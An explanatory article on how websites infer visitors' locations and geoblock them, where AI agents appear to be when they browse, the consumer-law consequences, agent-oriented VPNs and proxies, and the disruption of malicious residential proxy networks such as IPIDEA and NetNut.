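# AI agents, geoblocking and the use of VPNs or proxies to change apparent location

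## How websites tell where a visitor is, and why they block by region

Geoblocking means refusing or changing an online service based on where the visitor appears to be. A streaming service may offer different catalogues in Canada and France, a shop may quote a different price or decline the order, and a betting site may not open at all. The operator cannot directly see where the visitor is, so it infers a location from data about the connection, mainly the IP address it comes from. This inferred location is the visitor's apparent location, which may be wrong.

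An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks such as comparing flights or filling in a form by using websites itself. Its apparent location matters to several parties. The user requests the task, and the AI developer trains the model and sets rules for its conduct. Often a separate business deploys the agent, such as a travel company that puts one on its booking page, and that business may choose the servers and network connections the agent uses. The service the agent visits usually has no agreement with the developer or the deploying business and must decide how to respond from the connection alone. When a person browses at home, the device, the connection and the bank card are normally all in one country. An agent may run on a server elsewhere, so it matters what each signal measures.

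### From the device to the server

When someone in Lyon opens a shop's website, their device sends the request in packets, each carrying a source IP address so that the server can reply. Any relay along the way replaces that address with its own, so the server sees only the exit address, the last one before the service. The address itself doesn't contain a country, so the server, or a firewall in front of it, uses IP geolocation, which means looking up the address in a database that returns a country and usually a city and coordinates.

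The companies that sell these databases build them from several kinds of evidence. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) lists the records of the regional registries that hand out addresses, the routing announcements networks exchange, the location lists operators publish for their own networks, and measurements of delay. The vendor then groups neighbouring addresses into ranges and assigns one location to each range.

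Delay limits how far away a machine can be, because a signal in optical fibre covers about 204 km in a millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so a machine that answers after *t* milliseconds can be at most about 102 × *t* km from the measuring point, or 1,020 km for an answer in 10 milliseconds. Measurements from several points give several circles, and the machine must lie where they overlap. Congestion and detours lengthen the delay and make the circles too large to help much in finding a machine. The circles are more useful for disproving a claimed location. If the database places an address outside the overlap, the database is wrong, provided the measuring points are where their owners say.

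### How often the lookup is right

IP geolocation identifies the correct country nearly all the time. The vendor MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy* reports a figure of 99.8% for its own data. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), independent researchers at Virginia Tech, checked four widely used databases against 37,302 observations in 175 countries, taken from volunteers' measuring devices and from schools with recorded GPS positions. Each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. The errors were clustered. Some German connections were placed in France, and two of the databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

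Marques and Gasser found lower figures. On the last day of their study, 30 June 2026, the four databases' country estimates were physically possible for 93.6% to 98.7% of addresses under IPv4, the older numbering system, and for only 80.7% to 89.0% under the newer IPv6. The test is lenient, since a possible estimate can still be wrong. Both researchers work for IPinfo, one of the four vendors and the one that scored highest. The gap between the two studies probably has more to do with what they measured than with this affiliation. The IPinfo sample held many routers and machines in hosting centres, which are harder to locate than ordinary subscribers' connections. Among IPv4 addresses that never appeared as routers, even the exact coordinates were possible for 96.9% to 98.9%. The harder addresses matter here because many agents run in hosting centres.

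Accuracy drops quickly below the country level. MaxMind estimates that it identifies the right state for about 80% of American addresses and the right city, to within 50 km, for 66%. Worldwide, MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* gives a range of 20% to 75% for cities, though individual countries can fall well outside it. In MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide*, 96% of addresses in Armenia are placed within 50 km, compared with 55% in Algeria. Even for fixed servers that network operators run for public testing, the most accurate vendor in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) named the right city only 78.3% of the time.

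The kind of connection makes a large difference. Nabi and colleagues found a median error of 3 to 16 km on fixed lines, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. So does the continent:

| Continent | Observations misplaced by more than 100 km (range across four databases) |
|---|---|
| Europe | 9–20% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Africa | 66–72% |

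Most of this error arises because the databases assign a single location to each range of addresses. About 70% of the mobile ranges in the study stretched over more than 100 km, so no single point could have been right for everyone in them. Mobile carriers also share one public address among many subscribers, and an address can pass within minutes between people hundreds of kilometres apart. Paying for better data hardly helps. The commercial version of one database had the same median error on mobile networks as its free version, 186 km. Blocking a whole country therefore works tolerably well against ordinary home connections, but a rule that depends on the visitor's state or province, as American betting rules do, needs better evidence than an IP address.

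### The other signals

A website can ask the browser for the device's position. *Geolocation API* (2022), a standard from the web consortium W3C, lets a page have the coordinates if the user grants permission. W3C published an updated version in March 2026, according to CADE's *W3C updates geolocation standard for web applications*. The coordinates may come from satellite positioning, nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth equipment, mobile masts, the IP address or user input, and the standard does not guarantee that they are correct. They describe only the device running the browser, so if an agent controls a cloud browser, which runs on a remote server, the correct position is that of the server.

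Browsers also reveal weaker hints about location without asking the user. According to MDN, a reference site for developers, they send a list of preferred languages with each request, and a script on the page can read the time zone and regional settings. A browser set to Portuguese proves little about where its owner is. These settings are more useful to services when they conflict with the location of the IP address. Fingerprint's *Region blocking*, a page from a company that sells visitor-identification software, describes an IP address in one country and a device clock set to another as a strong indicator of a faked location. A traveller who hasn't reset their laptop's clock would produce the same mismatch, and so would an agent that runs on a foreign server but keeps its user's settings.

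Services also use what the customer has told them, such as the country chosen at sign-up, the card's billing address and the delivery address. These details describe the person rather than the connection, and they are harder to change because a bank has to accept the card and a parcel has to reach somebody.

Tax law shows how the pieces fit together. Sellers of digital services to consumers in the EU generally owe value added tax according to where the customer lives, so they need a defensible answer to that question. The rules of the European Union (2025) set out what counts as evidence:

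- the billing address
- the IP address of the device, or any other method of geolocation
- bank details
- the country code on the phone's SIM card
- the location of the customer's fixed line
- other commercially relevant information

Under European tax law, a seller of digital services normally needs two pieces of evidence of a customer's location that do not contradict each other. European sellers with no more than €100,000 of such sales a year need only one, if it comes from someone other than the seller or the customer, such as a payment company. For a service delivered over a mobile network, the law presumes that the customer is in the country of the SIM card. An IP address alone is therefore fairly weak evidence by this standard, though many websites refuse visitors based on nothing else.

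### VPNs and proxies

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN operator's server, which passes it on. The website sees the server's address, so, as MaxMind acknowledges, a database can locate the server but not the person using it. Companies use VPNs to give staff access to internal systems, and individuals use them for privacy or to reach services in other countries. Hiding an address need not change the user's apparent country, since Apple's iCloud Private Relay replaces the user's address with one from the same general region. Location masking is the narrower practice of routing traffic so that a service infers the wrong location for the user.

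A proxy is also a relay, but it commonly handles the traffic of one program rather than the whole device. A datacentre proxy sits in a hosting centre and has an address that belongs to a hosting company, which makes it easy to spot. According to *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (Buchet, Kim and colleagues, 2026), geoblocking services keep lists of datacentre addresses used by VPNs and block every address on them.

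A residential proxy sends traffic through a device in somebody's home. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) defines these proxies by their exit addresses, which come from the blocks that registries allocate to consumer internet providers. The request therefore looks like it came from an ordinary household. The relay software gets onto those devices in various ways, including through malware. Customers face higher prices, data caps and a less reliable connection.

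VPN servers are not always in the country advertised. Dowling, Martins and Donnini tested 20 VPN services for IPinfo and found, in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, that 17 sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they advertised. Five offered a server in the Bahamas, and all five servers were in the United States. One answered a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, which by the arithmetic above puts it within about 28 km of the city. Widely used location databases often repeat the advertised country because they rely on what an address's owner declares, so a user can appear to be in a country that contains neither the user nor the server. At least some of those databases listed the wrong country for about 8,000 of roughly 150,000 VPN exit addresses. IPinfo has an interest in the result because it sells a rival database built on measurement, but the 0.27-millisecond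 reply is strong evidence that the server was not in the Bahamas.

### Where the check takes place

A government that wants to keep its residents from a foreign website usually has the traffic stopped on the way, at an internet provider or a national firewall. A service that geoblocks does so on its own server or in a filter just in front of it. Buchet and colleagues, at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, looked for this second kind of block. They drew 100,000 domains at random from the .com, .net and .org lists, found 33,561 that resolved to a working address, and examined the 5,684 that supported QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. They compared the pages each domain returned to visitors from Europe, the United States, India and Japan, and inspected the suspicious cases by hand, because a site that blocks a visitor as a suspected bot can look much like one that blocks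 the visitor's country.

The researchers found 111 geoblocked domains, about 2% of those examined. Forty were closed to India, 26 were closed to the EU but open to the United States, and 23 were open to the EU but closed to the United States. A random sample of registered domains consists largely of small sites, so the share among big shops and streaming services could be very different. The researchers conclude that the server enforces "a large portion" of geoblocking, but they don't give a percentage. Of the 111 domains, 93 used Cloudflare or Sucuri, which deliver and protect other people's websites, so many site owners seem to rely on a supplier's filter to block foreign visitors.

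The server or filter checks the exit address once, when the request arrives, and not again while it sends the response. Streamed video involves more checks only because the player repeatedly requests the next few seconds of video, and YouTube's servers, which the team also tested, check each new request.

A blocked visitor typically gets an error code, either 403 (forbidden) or 451 (unavailable for legal reasons), or a page explaining the block. *Access restricted*, the standard notice from the WordPress plugin IP Location Block, tells visitors that the site's owner allows access only from certain countries or regions. It suggests that anyone on a VPN, proxy or work network reconnect from their usual network, and that anyone who suspects a mistake write to the owner.

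### Why services block by region

Some websites block by region to protect their prices, because a company that charges less in poorer countries loses money if customers in richer ones can buy there too. Others block because of licensing. The right to show a film or publish a book is commonly sold country by country, and Mondaq's *IP Rights In A Borderless Internet* describes geoblocking as a way for a website available worldwide to respect rights that apply only in certain countries. Some sites block to avoid the cost of complying with local rules. When the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, many websites, including American news sites, shut out European visitors for this reason. Such rules burden small organisations most, a complaint that Wikimedia Foundation's *Online age verification explained (Part 3/3)* (2026) makes about the spread of national age-check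 laws. A site may also block a country that sends it few customers and a lot of fraud or hostile traffic. In other cases the operator has little choice, because gambling and financial firms may serve only the places where the law or their licence lets them, sanctions bar dealings with certain countries, and some governments order services to withhold material from people in their territory.

A regional block is a commercial restriction if a business chooses it, for example to charge different prices in different regions or to honour a licensing contract, and a legal restriction if a law, a regulator or a licence condition requires it. The two can be close. The GDPR regulated how websites treat Europeans' data but did not require them to turn Europeans away, so the blocks that followed were commercial restrictions adopted because of a law. A visitor often cannot tell which kind of restriction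 it has met. The 451 code suggests a legal one, but operators do not always use it. The WordPress notice gives the reason only as "Location rule", which could describe either kind.

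## Where an AI agent appears to be

An agent's exit address belongs to whatever network its browser or search tool runs on. Companies usually choose that network for cost or speed, so an agent can have an apparent location that nobody chose deliberately. For example, Agora sells software for voice agents, and its *Restrict where agent can run* explains that, by default, the system looks up the IP address behind the language model's URL and starts the agent in the matching region. If someone in Singapore calls an agent whose model has an American address, the agent runs in America. If no server is free there, the system moves the agent to the nearest region that has one.

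### Four ways to run an agent

Some agents work inside the user's own browser. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested eight products, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and Perplexity's Comet, a complete browser that runs on the user's computer. Both send page requests over the user's own connection, so websites receive requests from the same home or office IP address as when the user browses directly. The user can change that address by switching networks or turning on a VPN. Seven of the eight products worked only with a model on a company's servers, but this doesn't affect the address, because the browser sends the model a description of the page, receives an instruction back, and contacts the website itself.

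With a cloud browser, the browser is also on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work, the version of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, has a browser on a separate computer and can keep working after the user's computer is off. The service receives an address that OpenAI or its hosting supplier controls. The cloud browser also has its own cookies and doesn't use sign-ins from the user's device, so a shop that would normally recognise a returning German customer can't do so until the user signs in. Users can take over the cloud browser from their phone when the agent gets stuck, but the pages still load on the remote computer, so the shop doesn't receive the phone's address.

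Businesses can rent cloud browsers for their own agents. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers one called AgentCore Browser and lets the business pick the region it runs in. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) lists 14 regions, including Northern Virginia, Frankfurt, Mumbai and Tokyo. Unless the business adds a proxy, the traffic leaves from AWS addresses that change from time to time. AWS's *Using browser proxies* warns that healthcare and financial sites often respond to a changed address by making the agent log in again.

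Some products use both arrangements. The agent Gemini Spark can work through the Chrome browser on the user's computer or through a separate remote browser, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Two similar requests from the same person could therefore reach an online shop from different countries.

A search or fetch tool gives the model web content without a browser that the user can watch. Anthropic's programming interface, for example, runs the searches itself and passes the results to Claude. The websites that such a tool visits receive requests from a server belonging to the AI company or a search partner. In 2024, ChatGPT gave a user an IP address and cited address-checking websites as its source. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that those sites would have detected the address of ChatGPT's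 data centre. *Web search*, from OpenAI, explains that developers can limit OpenAI's search tool to cached or indexed pages. The website then receives no request at the time of the search, and the model gets the version that the site served to the machine that collected the page.

Developers can also run the whole agent on a rented server. Ukani and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, which controls an entire desktop, in a packaged Linux system with Firefox installed. A developer could put the same package on a rented machine in almost any country. The exit address then belongs to the hosting company. The developer chooses the country where the server is rented, and the user may never learn which one it is.

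| Where the agent works | Address the service sees | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser | The user's home, office or mobile connection | The user, or the user's employer |
| A cloud browser | The operator's server, or a proxy | The operator, or the business renting the browser |
| A search or fetch tool | A server of the AI company or its search partner; none for a stored copy | The AI company or its partner |
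| A rented server | The hosting company's server, or a proxy | Whoever rents the server |

Some operators make their agents easy to recognise. Google publishes the IP address ranges its hosted agents use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes a cryptographic signature on each request, which a website can check to confirm the request came from ChatGPT. The signature identifies the company that runs the browser, but not the user's country.

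### Settings that pass on the user's location

AI companies have partly solved this problem for search. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers give the search tool a user's approximate location, as a city, region, country or time zone. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes this as a way to localise results. A developer who enters Berlin should get more German restaurants and shops, but the setting does not change the IP address the agent browses from. If the agent then opens one of those shops' websites in a browser running in Virginia, the visit still appears to come from the United States.

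In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI supplies the user's location for searches. Its *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT estimates a general location from the user's IP address and may share that location, but not the address, with search providers. For example, a request from San Francisco for restaurants "near me" might become a search for the top restaurants in San Francisco. Users can also choose to share their device's location, which is off by default. Any error in the IP-based estimate carries over into the search, so a user on a VPN may get results for the VPN server's city.

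A model may also be given a location when the developer leaves the setting blank. In *Models are told the user is in the USA when using the web tool* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer found that switching on web search without a location led GPT-5.5 to assume the user was in the United States. The model quoted a line in its instructions giving that as the estimated location. Someone replied that the behaviour was "currently expected" and advised developers to set the location themselves. Another participant tried a search in Japanese, and the model reported no location, so the default may not apply in every configuration. The original poster worked around the default by sending the location setting without a country.

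Agents sometimes try to work out the location themselves. Ukani and colleagues built a test shop that hid its price until the visitor entered a postcode. In one run, ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, looked up a postcode from an IP address and submitted it. Its browser ran in the cloud, so an IP lookup would ordinarily return the data centre's location. An agent that does this can give a shop the wrong delivery area without anyone intending it.

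### The model, the browser and the user

AI companies also sell settings that control where processing happens, which is easily confused with where the agent appears to be. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two of them. The inference setting determines where the model runs. By default, a request may go to any available part of the world, but a customer can restrict it to the United States for 1.1 times the standard price on recent models. The workspace setting determines where Anthropic stores data and executes code, and the United States is the only option. A business in Munich can therefore have the model running in one country and the agent's code running in another.

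A website can't directly see where the model runs. It receives requests from the browser or the code, so the agent's apparent location depends on the machine that sends them. OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT* offers eligible organisations a guarantee that the model will process their content only within a supported region. This can help an organisation follow its own data policy, but it doesn't give the agent a local IP address. It also doesn't change where connected services process data. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* notes that Slack or Google Drive may still process data outside the United States.

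Businesses that need to control the machine that sends an agent's requests must choose a region for the browser or run the tools themselves. Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, lets a customer host the environment where the agent's tools run, while Anthropic still runs the model. The regional setting in Agora keeps Agora's part of a voice agent in the chosen region wherever the caller is, though distant callers get a poorer connection.

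The user's location is separate from both of these. The AI company may know it roughly from the user's IP address, and the service may learn it later from an account or a delivery address. But when the first page loads, the service often knows only the browser's location.

### A trip booked from Berlin through Virginia

Suppose a woman in Berlin asks a cloud agent to book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel there. The agent's browser runs in Northern Virginia. It opens a travel site that has German and American versions. The site looks up the browser's exit IP address and serves the American version, which shows prices in dollars instead of the euros she would have seen at home.

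A site may block an agent before the agent sees any prices. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports October 2026 tests of how merchants' websites treat automated visitors that identify themselves. Neither a simple bot nor an automated browser could read the home page at 43% of the 35 travel sites, compared with 18.9% of all 555 sites tested. An agent blocked in Virginia might therefore mistake a block on bots for a block on American visitors. OpenAI warns that a website may block its cloud browser even when the same page opens normally in the user's own browser.

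If the agent does get in, the next difference is the consent notice. European rules require a website to ask before storing cookies it doesn't strictly need, so the German version would open with a banner. The American version may show none, or a notice written for American state laws. The user may lose less than it seems, because an agent doesn't necessarily answer a banner as she would. Ukani and colleagues tested banners that the agent could ignore, banners that covered the page, and a page that required a choice before it would load. Four of the eight products accepted all cookies in at least one of these tests. ChatGPT Agent did so only when the page required a choice, while Google's Project Mariner told the user about the banner and asked what to do.

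Then the agent compares offers. Hotels and airlines may release different rooms or fares to different markets, and a tour operator that sells only in Germany may not appear at all. Prices may also differ in whether they include tax. A German consumer should see a total that includes it. In the United States, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues explain, a federal rule in force since May 2025 requires sellers of short-term lodging to show a total price but lets them leave out government charges until just before the customer agrees to pay. In their trial, one resort page gave a nightly rate, stated that it included a mandatory charge, and did not mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether the stay fitted it. The tax due on the Lisbon hotel is the same in either case, since Portuguese VAT on a hotel stay depends on where the hotel is. An agent that compares an American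 price without tax with a German price that includes it may choose the wrong hotel.

At checkout the agent enters a German passenger's name, a Berlin billing address and a German bank card. The site now has good evidence that the customer is German, but the connection comes from an exit address in Virginia. The site might switch to the German price, carry on in dollars, or treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud and decline the card. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask the user to confirm before it makes a booking or a payment, which gives her a chance to notice the currency. She is less likely to notice that the terms specify an American state's law and require disputes to go to arbitration, or that they omit rights the German version would have listed.

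### Which rules still follow the traveller

The travel site chose its American version based on the browser's IP address. Which law binds the site depends on other facts, so it may apply different rules from the ones it must obey.

The GDPR covers a company established in the EU when it handles personal data in the course of that establishment's activities. It also covers a company outside the EU that handles data about people in the EU, if it offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour there. The user is in Berlin throughout, and the location of her agent's browser isn't part of the test, so the remaining question is whether the company was offering its services to people in the EU. Taking orders in German and pricing in euros would very likely show that it was, though having a website that opens in Germany would not be enough. The travel site in the example has a German version,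 so the GDPR should protect her booking details even though she was shown an American privacy notice. The consent rule for cookies comes from a separate directive, which protects the user's "terminal equipment", and it is unclear whether a rented browser in Virginia counts as hers.

EU consumer law uses a similar test. Under the Rome I regulation, which decides what country's law governs a contract, a consumer generally keeps the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually lives if the trader directs its business there and the contract falls within that business. Terms that choose Delaware law cannot remove them. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that having a website accessible in a country is not enough to show that a trader directs its business there, but that signs such as a foreign currency or telephone numbers with an international code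 can show it. In *Emrek* (2013), which concerned the closely related rules on where a consumer can sue, the court added that the consumer need not show that the trader's efforts to attract customers in her country led to the contract. That helps a traveller whose agent never saw the German version. The company could still argue that a sale through its American site falls outside the business it directs at Germany, but the argument would be weaker once the booking form contained a Berlin address.

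Travel also has exceptions. The Rome I protection doesn't cover services supplied entirely outside the consumer's home country, such as a hotel stay in Lisbon, or transport sold on its own. It does cover a package that combines the two for a single price. European passenger rights, including compensation for some long delays, apply to flights leaving an EU airport whatever the airline's nationality and wherever the booking was made, as do the rules requiring airlines to show the full fare with taxes. Both cover a flight from Berlin, even if the American page mentions neither. If that page also omits the EU's 14-day right to cancel an online purchase, a consumer booking a hotel room for particular dates loses nothing, because the right doesn't apply to such bookings.

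The agent's location can still affect the user's legal position by changing which sellers the agent finds. Suppose the Virginia browser finds a small agency that advertises only to Americans and takes payment only in dollars. The agency doesn't direct its business at Germany, so the GDPR and German consumer law may well not apply to the booking, even though the customer is in Berlin. A browser in Germany would probably have found a seller that those laws cover. Some other rules, including certain sanctions, do depend on where a server or company is.

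### Restoring the user's location

Location restoring means routing a remote agent's traffic so that a service infers the user's actual location. If a user in Berlin has an agent whose browser runs in Virginia, the agent's operator would use a proxy to give the browser a German exit address. A travel site would then look up that address and most likely serve its German version. The proxy gives the site more accurate information about the customer's location, since the Virginia address was correct for the browser but misleading about the customer.

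According to AWS's documentation, a business starting a browser session supplies the address of a proxy server that it owns or manages, and the browser connects through that server from the outset. The business can send different websites through different proxies, up to five by default, but it cannot change the arrangement during a session. AWS cautions that the setting applies to the browser and does not guarantee that all traffic will go through the proxy, so a business that needs certainty must also control the network around the browser. Otherwise, a site could receive some requests from Germany and others from Virginia. Browserbase's *Proxies* describes a service with built-in proxies, so the customer does not have to run a server, and lists consistent geolocation as a benefit.

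A simpler method is to start the browser in the user's country. AWS has a Frankfurt region, which would give an agent for a Berlin user a German address without a proxy. For a user in Lisbon, the nearest of the 14 regions are in other countries, so the agent would need a proxy. Either way, the address may belong to a hosting company, and a site that blocks datacentre addresses would then refuse it. The browser's language and time zone should also match the user's, so that they don't conflict with the address. An operator can do all this and keep the signature that identifies the agent, so the agent doesn't have to pose as a human.

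To restore a user's location, an operator has to know where the user is. An operator that copies the country from the user's IP address will get the wrong one if the user is on a VPN with a server abroad, so asking the user is more reliable. When the user is travelling, the answer can depend on the law in question. A Berliner on holiday in New York is in the United States under the GDPR's test for foreign companies, but she still habitually lives in Germany under consumer law. Restoring her location would give her agent a New York IP address, so the site would need her home address to identify the consumer protections that apply to her.

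The same German proxy would mask the location of a user in Chicago. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports proxy configuration* (2026) advertises access to geographically restricted content alongside compliance and regional price checks, so customers can use the feature for either purpose. An investigator who knows only that an agent used a German exit address can't tell whether the operator was restoring a location or masking one without also knowing where the user was.

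## How an agent can be made to appear somewhere else

A business that rents a cloud browser can route its traffic through a proxy. Someone whose agent runs on a laptop used to have fewer options, mainly a VPN that made the whole device appear to be in another country. In 2026, several VPN companies began selling connections meant only for agents.

### VPNs that the agent switches on

The security company Bitdefender released a free, Mac-only public beta of its VPN for AI Agents on 22 September 2026. Unlike a conventional VPN, which keeps one tunnel open for everything on the device, it opens a separate connection for each task and closes it when the task ends. It attaches to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI applications extra tools. When the agent calls it, the software creates an isolated container, sends the agent's requests through a Bitdefender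 server, and then deletes the container along with its cookies and cache. The user's own browser stays on the normal connection.

According to FutureFive's *Bitdefender launches free VPN for AI agents in beta* (2026), four applications can use Bitdefender's VPN without manual configuration: Claude Desktop, Cursor, Codex and OpenCode. However, the VPN masks an agent's location only when the agent sends its requests through Bitdefender's tools, according to Digital Trends' *Bitdefender’s new VPN is built for AI agents*. If the application uses its own networking tools instead, that traffic may leave over the user's regular connection.

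Bitdefender advertises its VPN for AI agents partly for privacy, such as when researching a health question or working on public Wi-Fi. It also advertises the VPN for reaching other markets, including for region-specific research, comparing prices across regions, and making transactions in several regions in a single pass. The company says agents can "work past geo-blocks and region-locked content". *Bitdefender launches a VPN built for AI agents* (Stan, 2026) explains that the tool can send a single request through a chosen country, which would let a business check how its page looks to customers there.

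An agent that browses from the user's own laptop normally appears in the right location already, so a foreign exit address makes its apparent location wrong. This is location masking, whatever the purpose. *Bitdefender first to launch free 'temporary' VPN for AI Agents* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Bitdefender says its tool does not override a website's terms or rate limits, and the user still has to find out what those terms are.

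Several competitors offer something similar:

- Norton's VPN for Agents can hold tunnels open in several countries at the same time, according to Tom's Guide's *Norton VPN launches VPN for Agents*.
- ExpressVPN lets coding assistants control its desktop app, and suggests using this to test software that behaves differently by location. The feature is off unless the user turns it on.
- PrivadoVPN has a comparable setting. TechRadar's *Privado VPN unveils an MCP server on Windows and macOS* describes the list of such providers as growing but still small.
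- Windscribe works with OpenClaw, a platform for agents that people often leave running at home. Tom's Guide's *Windscribe's new OpenClaw integration* explains that the agent can connect, switch location and disconnect without any input from the user.

The last of these, Windscribe's integration, lets the model choose the country in the middle of a task. With an ordinary VPN, a person chooses it for every program on the device. X-VPN (2026), which sells a similar tool, complains that an agent needing content from another region has to stop and wait while a human changes servers. The company treats that pause as a defect to remove, but it is also when the user would have learned that the task depended on appearing to be in another country and could have refused.

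### Country settings and web access sold as a tool

Developers using cloud browsers, such as those from AWS and Browserbase, set the apparent country at the start of a session by choosing a region or proxy. This choice usually doesn't involve the model, and the user may never see it.

Other suppliers do the browsing for the agent. The agent calls a tool with a question or a web address, and the supplier fetches the page over its own network and returns the text. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that began by selling proxies, now sells web access in this form. In December 2026 the agent-building platform nexos.ai added Oxylabs' tool so that companies' agents could track competitors' published prices, among other things, according to *nexos.ai builds partner ecosystem for enterprise AI agents* (2026). An agent that gets its pages this way may not know which country its request appeared to come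 from. If a price comes back in dollars, the agent can't tell whether the shop charges everyone in dollars or the supplier used an American connection, unless the tool reports the exit country.

The business is large. Oxylabs (2026) announced in July that it had more than 350,000 customers and that the investment firm Warburg Pincus had invested $130 million in it at a valuation of about $3.6 billion. Entrepreneur's *Oxylabs Takes $130 Million to Accelerate Data Infrastructure Ambitions* adds that the company's recurring revenue had reached $350 million a year and its network handled billions of requests a day.

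On 13 October 2026, Oxylabs and four other scraping and proxy companies joined under a parent company called Source. *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands* (Amir, 2026) describes Source as an umbrella company for firms that already had links with one another. Source says that AI agents have quadrupled demand for its services. Its chief executive, Vytautas Savickas, told Bloomberg that eight of the ten largest developers of language models use the group's infrastructure. He would not name them, citing confidentiality agreements. Inc. Russia, which relays the interview, also reports that the group expanded its processing capacity about tenfold in the first half of the year.

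These figures come from a seller and measure demand for web data in general. A company that collects millions of prices, for example, may buy proxies only to spread its requests over many addresses so that none hits a limit, and may not care which countries the addresses are in. The growth is probably real, given how much capacity the group has had to add, but the figures don't measure how many agents appear to be in the wrong country or how many do so on purpose.

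### Whose home connections these are

A residential proxy network needs the internet connections of many households. Some households agree to share theirs for money. For example, Honeygain, an app that Amir mentions, pays people for bandwidth they aren't using.

Many other households become part of a proxy network without choosing to. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), this commonly happens when a device is sold with malware already on it or when its owner installs an app with hidden proxy code. IPIDEA, which Google called the world's largest residential proxy network, paid app developers to include its ready-made packages of code. People who installed such an app often did not know what it did, according to SC Media's *Google disrupts IPIDEA residential proxy network used in cybercrime*.

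Once on a device, the code contacted a first server, sent it some diagnostic information and received the addresses of a second group of servers. It then repeatedly checked those servers for tasks and relayed whatever they sent through the owner's IP address. The same code came with three free VPN apps, Galleon VPN, Radish VPN and Aman VPN, so strangers used the IP addresses of some people who had installed a VPN to hide them.

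Televisions are another source. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that the proxy-tracking company Spur found code of this type in 42% of the apps available for LG smart TVs and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. The share of televisions affected could be much lower, since Spur counted apps and most owners install only a few. Even so, probably few people who download a television app expect it to rent out their internet connection.

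### The action against IPIDEA

On 28 January 2026 Google announced that it had taken legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices in the IPIDEA network, and had set Android's built-in protection to act against apps that contained the code, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). IPIDEA had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026).

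Google's researchers had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's exit addresses in a single week that month. Some came from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and their activities included breaking into companies' online software and trying common passwords against many accounts. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) notes that proxy networks resell one another's capacity. This makes the count less precise, because some of the groups may have bought their access from another brand. The count also doesn't show what share of the traffic was criminal.

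The harm to the household doesn't depend on that share. Other people's traffic appears to come from its address, so websites may treat the family's own visits as suspicious and its internet provider may block it. Google also warns that an outsider who enters through the relay can reach other private devices on the home network. An agent that uses the address to look up a hotel price does little harm by itself, but its operator is paying into a system that gives other people's home IP addresses a bad reputation, often without their consent.

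Closing IPIDEA's domains did not end the trade. Google found that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and become resellers. In July 2026 Google, the FBI and other partners acted against a second network, NetNut, which Google estimated had at least 2 million devices. Google had observed 316 threat groups using suspected NetNut addresses in one week of June. Krebs on Security describes the customers' main uses as abusive traffic, including advertising fraud, account takeover and mass scraping, though many ordinary businesses also pay for mass scraping.

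NetNut's parent, Alarum Technologies, is an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. It had described the platform as a service in which people consented to share bandwidth. According to TechSpot, independent technical reviews found that the software did not clearly notify users or ask for meaningful consent. Google is highly confident that many popular proxy brands were selling NetNut's network under their own names, though it did not list them. IPIDEA had traded under more than a dozen names.

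A business that wants residential addresses for its agents learns little from a supplier's name or promises. Oxylabs, for example, calls itself a responsible, compliant and ethical operator. To check this claim, a customer would need to know which apps recruited the households, what those apps told people, and whether the supplier adds addresses from other networks. Google advises consumers to be extremely wary even of apps that openly pay for unused bandwidth, because malicious networks use them to grow.

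### Relays that keep the region

Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which comes with the company's paid storage plans, hides a user's IP address but doesn't let the user appear to be in another country. It sends Safari browsing through two relays. Apple runs the first, which receives the user's IP address but can't read the name of the requested website. Another company runs the second, which handles the website's name but doesn't receive the user's address. The second relay gives the request an exit address that represents the user's approximate area. Users who want more privacy can have the exit address drawn from anywhere in the same country and time zone.

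Apple publishes the exit addresses and the region each one represents, so location databases can place them correctly. A shop that looks up the address of a visitor from Berlin should still get Germany as the country. The wider setting can place someone in the wrong city, but country-level blocking still works.

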